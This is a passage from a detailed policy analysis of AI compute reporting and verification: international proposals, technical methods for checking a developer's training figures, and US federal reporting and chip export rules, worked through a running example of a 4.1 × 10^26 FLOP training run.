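Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that the organisation should acquire stronger powers later. Huang wants binding safety standards for high-risk AI, monitoring of compliance and a system for reporting incidents. States would first agree on a general treaty and then add protocols with more specific duties as they became willing to accept them. One model is civil aviation, where a country that departs from an international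 standard has to notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. Even reluctant governments might accept a similarly light duty for AI, and it would at least show where national AI rules differ.

Huang also suggests a shared pool of computing power for members, to reduce inequality between countries. This may also be the most practical way to get reports from firms, because it would give the organisation something to offer in return, as ICANN has with domain names. The organisation could reasonably require a small developer that wanted time on the shared chips to declare what it was training. But the biggest developers have their own chips and could ignore the offer.

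The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each country must report on what it has done to apply the convention to a conference of the countries that have joined.

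Governments, not companies, report under the convention. It deals with threats to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries have more freedom in applying it to private firms than to public authorities. They can apply its principles to companies directly or address the risks through other suitable measures. A government's report would therefore describe laws and policies, and might not mention the developer in the running example. The reporting duty could still help a future supervisor, because a country that has to explain its AI laws every few years will need officials who understand them.

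### From Paris to Manchester

The Paris Call of November 2026 is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), stresses that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

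The promise of alerts comes closer to a reporting duty for firms than anything in the September statement, because the companies themselves made it. A developer would normally be the first to know that its model had broken into a real system during a test, and an alert could warn other developers who might be about to run a similar test. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a company that took two months to send an alert could still claim to have kept its promise. The Paris Call is also only a declaration, so a company that broke its promise would face nothing worse than bad publicity.

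Canada signed both the September statement and the Paris Call, while France signed only the Paris Call. The French government evidently preferred an agreement that included companies and left out mandatory testing. OpenAI and Anthropic may be more willing to sign such an agreement, but it largely lets the firms that would be tested decide when testing is appropriate.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the call in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres can't impose a framework on anyone, and a year is very short given how long the IAEA needed for its model inspection agreement. A framework finished by November 2027 would most likely consist of principles and leave any duty to report to later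 negotiations.

Britain wants to lead some of those negotiations. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could become a reporting duty, depending on what firms would have to disclose and to whom. If firms only had to publish the information, the result might be much like the OECD reports. A duty to send it to an office with technical staff would be a real advance, but the G20 has no permanent secretariat, so another organisation would have to receive the reports.

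The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which joined the September statement. That makes it the most useful place to seek an agreement. It is also the hardest, because the G20 works by consensus and the American president has already rejected international regulation. Burnham may get American support for a text about voluntary disclosure, but an inspectorate looks unachievable under this administration.

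In early December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Most of the drafters who would keep national regulators recommend the opposite order, with good reason. Under Burnham's order, if the G20 agreed on disclosure in 2027, Parliament would only then start writing the law needed to make developers disclose anything. His order would avoid having to rewrite a British law to fit a later agreement, but that seems a smaller problem than having no law when the agreement is reached.

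### What the three firms owe today

The developer in the running example doesn't have to report its training run to any international body before, during or after the 100 days. If it comes from an eligible country, it can fill in the OECD's questionnaire, but it doesn't have to mention the run there. If it has signed the Paris Call, it has promised to share an alert if something goes seriously wrong, but breaking that promise would have no legal consequences under the declaration.

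The cloud provider could also file with the OECD, as Microsoft and Amazon, which both run large cloud businesses, have done. But version 2.0 sorts organisations into model developers, application developers and deployers, and a firm that only rents out computing power doesn't fit any of these. It would have nowhere obvious to report that one customer had used 288 million chip-hours.

The current arrangements are even less relevant to the leasing company, which neither builds nor uses AI. None of the calls made in 2026 clearly applies to a firm that only owns chips. It could move all 120,000 chips to another country without having to notify any international organisation, although national export rules might well apply.

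## How a supervisory body could check the reports

A supervisory body could check a figure such as the 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the running example much more easily than the answers on the OECD's form, because a training run of that size also leaves records with the cloud provider, the chip owner and the electricity company. A developer that wanted to lie would have to make its report consistent with all of those records.

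### Testing the developer's figure

The total computation is the number of chips the developer used multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers also apply it and report each large customer's total twice a year.

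Outsiders can supply the first three numbers. The chipmaker publishes the peak speed, and the cloud provider's bills should show 288 million chip-hours. The electricity meter provides a separate check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). The 120,000 chips in the running example are about as fast as H100s, so at the same rate they would draw 120 MW and use 288 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days.

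Suppose the developer reports only half its true total, 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If it claims to have used 60,000 chips, or to have trained for 50 days, the bills and the meter will both show about twice what those figures imply. Lying about utilisation would be harder to detect, because the chip-hours would still match if it claimed 20% instead of 40%. The false rate wouldn't look odd either, since *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

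A supervisor that knew only the chip-hours would have to accept any total between 2.1 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above 10^26 and below 10^27, so if the reporting threshold were at either of those levels, the supervisor wouldn't need a more precise figure. With a threshold of 3 × 10^26, it would have to rely on the developer's own figure to decide whether the developer had to report. The Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which here means between 2.9 × 10^26 and 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but an outsider couldn't confirm that from bills alone.

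Electricity meter readings help a little, because chips that work harder generally use more power. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a training run's utilisation and power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

A better check is to calculate the total a second way, from the model itself. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a small piece of text). Two of the six process the text and four work out how to correct the model. If the developer's model has 1.7 trillion parameters and learned from 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 1.7 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^13, or about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that claimed 20% utilisation would therefore also have to halve the number of parameters or tokens in its report, and an inspector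 could compare the parameters with the size of the model's files. (Some models use only part of themselves for each token, and only the active parameters count.)

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A 40% gap is therefore not evidence of cheating, but a developer should have to explain a threefold gap. The second method also requires the developer to reveal more, including the size of its model and training data, which it may regard as trade secrets.

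Two accurate reports can differ for other reasons. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally. If the developer had used 8-bit numbers throughout, the same chips at the same utilisation would have performed 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission also lets developers leave out safety tests and failed experiments, but the cloud provider still bills for them. The provider's total should therefore normally be somewhat higher than the developer's, and a lower total would be a warning sign.

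### What works now and what needs years

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to being ready for use. The table gives the paper's ratings where they exist. For satellites, staff and attached devices, the table relies on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Baker and colleagues.

| Evidence | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills and usage logs | Chip-hours for each customer | Usable now |
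| Electricity meters | Whether a large cluster was running | Usable now as a rough check |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | False records and hidden projects | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Needs engineering but no new research |
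| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is running | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Devices attached to a cluster | What the chips exchange and how much power they use | Needs research |
| Metering and proofs built into chips | How much a chip computed, and on what | Needs research, then years to spread |

Cloud providers already collect the data in the first row to bill their customers and detect fraud. Software can use it to guess what a customer is doing. In one set of tests, classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Developers that own their data centres have no billing records, and if a developer spreads its work over several providers, each holds only part of the record. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect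 fraud.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before giving the developer access to chips. The board considers this technically feasible. At least for developers that rent their chips, it would be a large improvement on checking the provider's bills after the model is finished.

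A chip registry would start from the manufacturer's sales records and add every later transfer. The supervisor would then know which 120,000 serial numbers to expect in the data centre. Sellers can forge documents, so inspectors would still have to check a small random sample of the chips. If 6,000 chips were missing and an inspector checked 100 serial numbers, the chance of finding nothing wrong would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If only 1,200 were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

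The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a real chip. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were meant to see non-working copies of the servers, with the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the machines work and examine the labels for tampering. A stronger test is to check a running chip's identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it.

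Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. The disruption would be limited because data centres already replace chips regularly. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% of the AI chips needed replacing each year. At that rate, the data centre in the running example would replace about 540 chips a year.

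A supervisor could check a chip's location more often by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 km away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and up to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is working on a version. The method works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it would miss chips that disappear from a warehouse.

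All these checks show where chips are or how long they ran. To learn what the chips computed, a supervisor would need new hardware or a great deal of access. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. The taxonomy cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started now, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The taxonomy's pessimistic estimate is that by about 2032 chip production will have spread too widely for a few governments to insist on such features.

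The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip checks to take "a few years" to develop. But among the experts whose estimates it reports, the most optimistic thought hardware good enough for use between rival states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to work without such hardware.

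Devices attached to existing clusters might fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy the data chips exchange, and sensors that would measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what the cluster did. The design is still a schematic, and each side's government would have to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with the device.

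Samar Ansari argues in the taxonomy that this hardware should meet a standard like the IAEA's, under which tampering doesn't have to be impossible but must leave evidence that an inspector can find later. A government with a good laboratory might defeat the protection on one chip, but doing so on 120,000 chips without leaving evidence would be very expensive.

### Data centres that nobody declared

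Even a perfect check of the declared chips would miss an undeclared cluster in another building. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an older nuclear inspection system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and the stronger version has had no known major failure.

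Satellites can reliably spot data centres above 10 MW, mainly from their cooling equipment. A site as large as the running example would draw about twelve times that much power, so it would be hard to hide. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. Smaller clusters would be easier to hide, since a cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a hotel, and one of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

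On these figures, high thresholds are much easier to enforce than low ones. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips of the kind in the running example would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10^24, the limit in the MIRI draft. MIRI's proposed register of every cluster above 16 H100s would depend mostly on paperwork and informants, because satellites couldn't find small clusters that owners failed to declare.

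Sales records give a rough limit on what could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for eight clusters like the running example, although the chips are probably scattered among many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out an actively hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Their detection limit is based on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites.

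Whistleblowers and interviews may reveal more about smaller sites than satellites do. Baker and colleagues consider both simple enough to start with little preparation. An engineer might report that a developer trained a model for 100 days but declared only 50, or interviewers might notice that two employees describe the same project differently. But a few loyal staff can run a small secret site, and in a country that punishes informants severely, employees at even a large site might stay quiet. A supervisor should offer whistleblowers protection from the first day, because it is cheap, but shouldn't rely on them to come forward.

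### How much should an inspector see?

Giving inspectors more access would also let a spy who became an inspector learn more. To confirm how a developer trained its model, an inspector might want the code, training data and weights, all of which are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Satellites can see a 120 MW site, though, so most of that information is already available.

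Baker found that governments have accepted similar exposure before. Almost every country has revealed where its nuclear energy sites are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. But sharing a model's weights would give away more than sharing a missile base's location, because a copy of the weights is the finished model.

The simplest protection is to let inspectors read the material only on the developer's premises, on machines they can't connect to anything else. The MIRI draft allows this and bars inspectors from taking data away. This protects weights well, because nobody can memorise the 3.4 terabytes that the running example's 1.7 trillion parameters take up at two bytes each. But an expert could remember a better training method after reading a page of code, so ideas are poorly protected. Developers would probably object more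 to code inspections than to any other check.

The supervisor could also test a model without seeing it, using confidential computing. Some recent chips support this feature, which keeps a program's data hidden even from the owner of the machine. The developer would supply its model and the supervisor a secret set of test questions. Both would review the testing program beforehand, and each would learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this can already support some kinds of verification, but probably wouldn't withstand every attack a government could try. In April 2026, Ansari found that the chip-based versions worked on single chips but not yet across the large clusters that train advanced models.

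A third approach, called proof of training, would check the training run itself without showing it to an inspector. During the run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and notes which data it used next. It gives the supervisor a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the fingerprint, but the supervisor can use it to detect any later change. After the run, the supervisor picks a few stretches of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and reports whether the results match.

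If the developer in the running example saved its weights 1,000 times, each stretch would cover 0.1% of the run, or about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A trusted cluster with 1,200 chips would need ten days to repeat one stretch at the same utilisation. That is practical for a few stretches, but slow if the supervisor has dozens of projects to check. Researchers haven't yet shown that such proofs are secure against a determined cheat. The method also tests only the work that a developer declares, so the supervisor would still have to compare the total with the chip-hours and find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

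The trusted computer could be in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. This seems the most promising arrangement for rivals such as the United States and China, since neither would have to send its models to the other. But the building would hold secrets from both sides and would be a very attractive target for spies. Deleting the models' weights after each check and keeping only the result would be safer.

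Ordinary cloud customers also have secrets to protect. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summarises safeguards proposed by nineteen researchers, including exempting small-scale computing from the rules. That would protect most customers, because few rent thousands of AI chips for months. It also gives governments a reason to keep thresholds high, even though some dangerous models may need too little computing to reach them.

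### What a count of computing misses

A supervisor could confirm every figure in a report and still overlook a dangerous model. Additional training for a particular task typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. In the running example, that is less than one day on the same cluster, too little to stand out on an electricity bill. A developer can also use a large model to teach a small one, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't change the training total.

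Erben and colleagues give the example of a Tülu model that the Allen Institute for AI trained to give answers that people prefer. This last stage of training used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The improvement is small, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve particular abilities much more, including dangerous ones.

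One response is to count more of the computing. The Commission counts later training and the computing used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards most of that data. It doesn't count the computing used to train a large model whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one, so a small model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre's rule, which adds the large model's computing, is better at catching models that get their abilities from a larger one, but it is harder to check because the larger model may belong to another company.

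Another reply is that a supervisor could use compute just to choose which models to examine. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which regulators would then examine in other ways. They consider it the best measure available before there is a model to test. In 2025, they saw no sign that most progress was coming from low-compute improvements to old models, but they acknowledged that the link between compute and ability had weakened. If it weakens further, the supervisor will need a second trigger for reporting, such as a duty to report any model that passes a test for a dangerous ability, however little compute it used.

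*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also look for the results of hidden research in the code at declared data centres. People might discover a better training method on a small hidden cluster, but they would often need a large one to make full use of it, and inspectors might recognise the method there. This would make hidden research less useful, but it depends on code inspections, the kind of check developers have most reason to resist.

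Governments could also lower the threshold as methods improve, but then they would have to find smaller clusters. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. The hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to train such a model today, but only about five weeks by then.

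## US federal rules on large training runs, cloud customers and chips

A supervisor can only check reports that firms are legally required to file. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, began writing rules to require such reports in 2023. Every quarter, developers would have reported large training runs and cluster owners would have reported their machines to the same office. The government dropped the plan in January 2025, before the quarterly filings began. Most of the remaining federal duties come from export controls, so they concern where chips go and who uses them abroad.

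### The 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order instructs government departments and can bind private firms only if it rests on a law that Congress has passed. The order's requirements for developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs.

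The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make weapons. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, developers had to report the results of any they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

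Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for.

The order set thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department chose its own. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered clusters that were in a single data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The running example exceeds both thresholds, with 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training and a peak speed of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, its real speed is less than half the cluster threshold. Peak speed was a sensible measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's utilisation figure.

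However, a cluster below the reporting threshold could still carry out a reportable training run. A cluster of 90,000 such chips would be too small to report, but at 40% utilisation it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days. The developer would have to report the run but the cluster's owner would not, so the government would have no second report to compare with the developer's.

On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a permanent rule, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. These companies were briefly required by law to report to the federal government.

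### Quarterly filings

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the survey permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Firms would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October to notify it of training runs above 10^26 operations and new clusters above 10^20 operations per second, including any planned for the next six months.

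The firm would have sent BIS a short notification. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, which the firm would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to supply anything missing from a filing and seven days to clarify an answer, unless BIS gave it longer. After filing once, a firm with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this every quarter, and could have stopped only after seven consecutive confirmations.

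If the developer in the running example planned to start training on 1 January 2027, its notification of 15 July 2026 would have included the run. If BIS had sent its questions promptly, it could have had the answers by the end of August, four months before training began. This timing is far better than under the chemical weapons calendar, where the report on the finished run would arrive in 2028.

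The proposal worked less well for late decisions. If the developer decided on 16 October and started the next day, its next notification would be due on 15 January, when 90 of the 100 days would have passed. BIS would probably get its answers after the model was finished. Few firms can rent 120,000 chips at a day's notice, but a company that trains models in its own data centres could switch its chips to a new project suddenly. A requirement to report changes of plan within a few days, as chemical plants must, would have closed most of this gap.

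The BIS proposal would have counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the industry's convention. It would have ignored the higher speed that chipmakers sometimes advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip some of the calculations. The proposal also raised the connection speed that defines a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some clusters with slower connections. But it left out the order's reference to a single data centre, so several buildings with fast links between them might have counted as one cluster.

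The proposal was less clear about what counted as one training run. The definition of training included fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to each run, and there was no rule for adding runs together. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 6 × 10^25 to improve it might have argued that neither run was large enough to report. The European Commission and Aguirre avoid this problem by adding up the computing used to produce the finished model.

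The questions for cluster owners were also underdeveloped. The topics BIS listed as required all concerned models: training, weights, test results and other safety or security matters. The list left out the order's requirement to report a cluster's location and computing power. BIS could have added it, since the list was a minimum, but the proposal gave cloud providers little idea of what they would eventually have to disclose. It also didn't specify whether the company that owned the chips or the one that ran them should file, and both could be said to have acquired or come into possession of a cluster.

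BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the number to grow, although the department could have raised the thresholds to limit this. Together the companies would have spent about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that comes to about 330 hours each, or more than 80 a quarter. The OECD's voluntary questionnaire takes three or four hours a year, so BIS evidently expected much more detail.

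### A defence law as the legal basis

BIS justified requiring the reports by citing their value to the defence industry. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government wanted to know which American models were reliable and secure enough for them. It also wanted to prepare for enemies using such models to develop weapons.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that parts of the order went well beyond the president's powers under the Defense Production Act. It said earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible problems of supply and production, while Biden was using it to regulate AI. This objection seems weaker against a survey of who has large clusters, because the Act expressly allows the government "to obtain information in order to perform industry studies". It seems stronger against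 quarterly questions about whether a model might copy itself, which look more like safety regulation. A law written for AI would have avoided this dispute over the president's powers.

The Act lets officials demand reports and inspect a firm's records and premises, but BIS didn't propose to use the inspection power. It planned to rely on what firms told it and to ask again if an answer was incomplete, so a false answer that looked complete could easily have gone unnoticed. The government could have added inspections later without new authority from Congress.

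The Act would also have made it difficult to pass the reports on to an international body. It bars the government from disclosing information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This protects firms' secrets well, but the indirect route would have required the president to make that determination or Congress to change the law.

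None of these requirements was tested. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule to carry out that order was still unfinished in the November 2024 version used for its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

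The Defense Production Act remains, so a future president could probably revive the reports without a vote in Congress, and the next one could drop them again just as easily. That would be a serious weakness for an international supervisor. Under a treaty that relied on an executive order for its American reports, the supervisor could lose its most important source of information in a single day. Trump's own order of June 2026 expanded government oversight of advanced models for national security, but the Congressional Research Service describes that oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing. (California and New York have passed laws of their own.)

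### Foreign customers of American cloud providers

Biden's order also called for a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president special powers over dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The emergency was foreign hacking, which the government had treated as one since 2015. Biden's message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*) presented the new duties as additional record-keeping and reporting about foreigners who use American cloud services.

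An American provider would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could help hackers. The report would have had to at least identify the customer and state that the training run existed. Until the department chose other criteria, a run counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The running example exceeds both thresholds. A foreign developer could have stayed under the second threshold by renting 90,000 chips and training for a month longer.

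Many customers don't buy directly from the provider. Suppose a Brazilian developer rents American computing power through a Portuguese reseller. The Commerce Department has little authority over the reseller, so the order made the American provider responsible for obtaining the report. The reseller would report the training run to the provider, which would forward the report to the department. If the reseller refused, the provider would have to stop it from reselling the service. A foreign reseller would therefore have had a reason to report even without a treaty, as with ICANN's contracts.

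Resellers would also have had to verify who their foreign customers were. The order listed the records they would keep:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets
- an email address and telephone number
- the Internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access.

These records would help investigators trace a hacker, who may rent one cheap server for an afternoon, but finding large training runs would require checking only the few customers who rent thousands of chips. The identity checks would have applied to any foreigner who opened an account with a foreign reseller, even to host a small website, unless the Commerce Department granted an exemption.

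The rule would also have missed important cases. It covered only foreign customers, so a provider wouldn't have had to report an American developer. A foreign company might have avoided a report by renting through a subsidiary incorporated in the United States. A Singaporean provider with its own American-made chips would have had no duties, because the rule applied only to American providers and their resellers. If reporting had put customers off, some would presumably have moved to such a provider.

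The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on foreign training runs.

### Reports attached to chip exports

Export controls survived the change of president because both parties want to keep the most advanced chips from the Chinese military. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship controlled chips to certain countries or customers. Its application already has to report what it is shipping and where, and BIS can require more information as a condition of approval.

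A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, for example, sets detailed conditions for exporting certain AI chips to China. The exporter has to show that American customers won't face a shortage, and its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An exporter that ships a million chips to American customers can send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, enough for four clusters like the running example. An independent laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the application includes a list of remote users.

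That list is the closest thing in these conditions to the abandoned cloud customer reports, but it has a different purpose, which is to show BIS whether a forbidden company is using the chips. If a permitted company trained a dangerous model on them, the exporter would have nothing further to report.

Other rules apply earlier in the supply chain, where a chip designer could tell its manufacturer that an AI chip was something less powerful. In January 2025, BIS therefore told chip manufacturers to vet new customers more carefully and report more about transactions with them, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains. Manufacturers also have to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data centre chip unless there is good evidence otherwise. The transaction reports would be a useful starting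 point for an international chip register.

BIS also controls chips by the buyer's nationality. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. BIS repeated this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent them there from somebody else.

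### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting was possible because BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network didn't count as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, greatly narrows this freedom. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

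Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Unlike the cloud customer rule, this rule depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so using a subsidiary in another country doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

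The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip in the running example performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units. If it works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the result is the same, so switching to that format wouldn't change a provider's total. The threshold is equivalent to 750 of these chips.

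This limit is much lower than the one for clusters in the 2024 proposal, which about 100,000 such chips would have reached. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS seems to want to limit the use of finished models as well as training, and the text mentions both.

The duty can also arise after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia serves a French developer and then rents 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese one, its owner or operator may need a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which could leave them unable to buy new chips.

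Some data centres may hesitate to apply, because an application would reveal their earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of those arrangements significant but contestable. BIS could encourage honest disclosure by promising not to punish firms that relied on its old position.

The rule requires data centres, foreign chip manufacturers and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners, and to keep good records showing that they did. This comes close to a know-your-customer rule, and it reaches foreign providers that the abandoned cloud rule would have missed. However, the new restrictions concern chips that go abroad and don't seem to cover data centres inside the United States. The abandoned rule would have made an American provider report a Chinese developer's large training run in Texas.

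BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling or diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips meets certain reporting requirements. These reports could give BIS a record of chips in those countries. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which have to wait for a licence.

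The rule may not be very hard to evade. Chips in several data centres count together if the sites share work as a single system. But a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of 20 unconnected providers and have 14,000 chips without any provider crossing the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on them because the connections between sites would be too slow. It could still run thousands of copies of a finished model, because the copies don't need to communicate much with each other.

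The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users, is another weak point. A provider would have to know whether a customer was using the chips for such a system or to train a language model, and a customer training a language model would have a reason to hide it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide each application case by case under a rule that, unusually, it didn't write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

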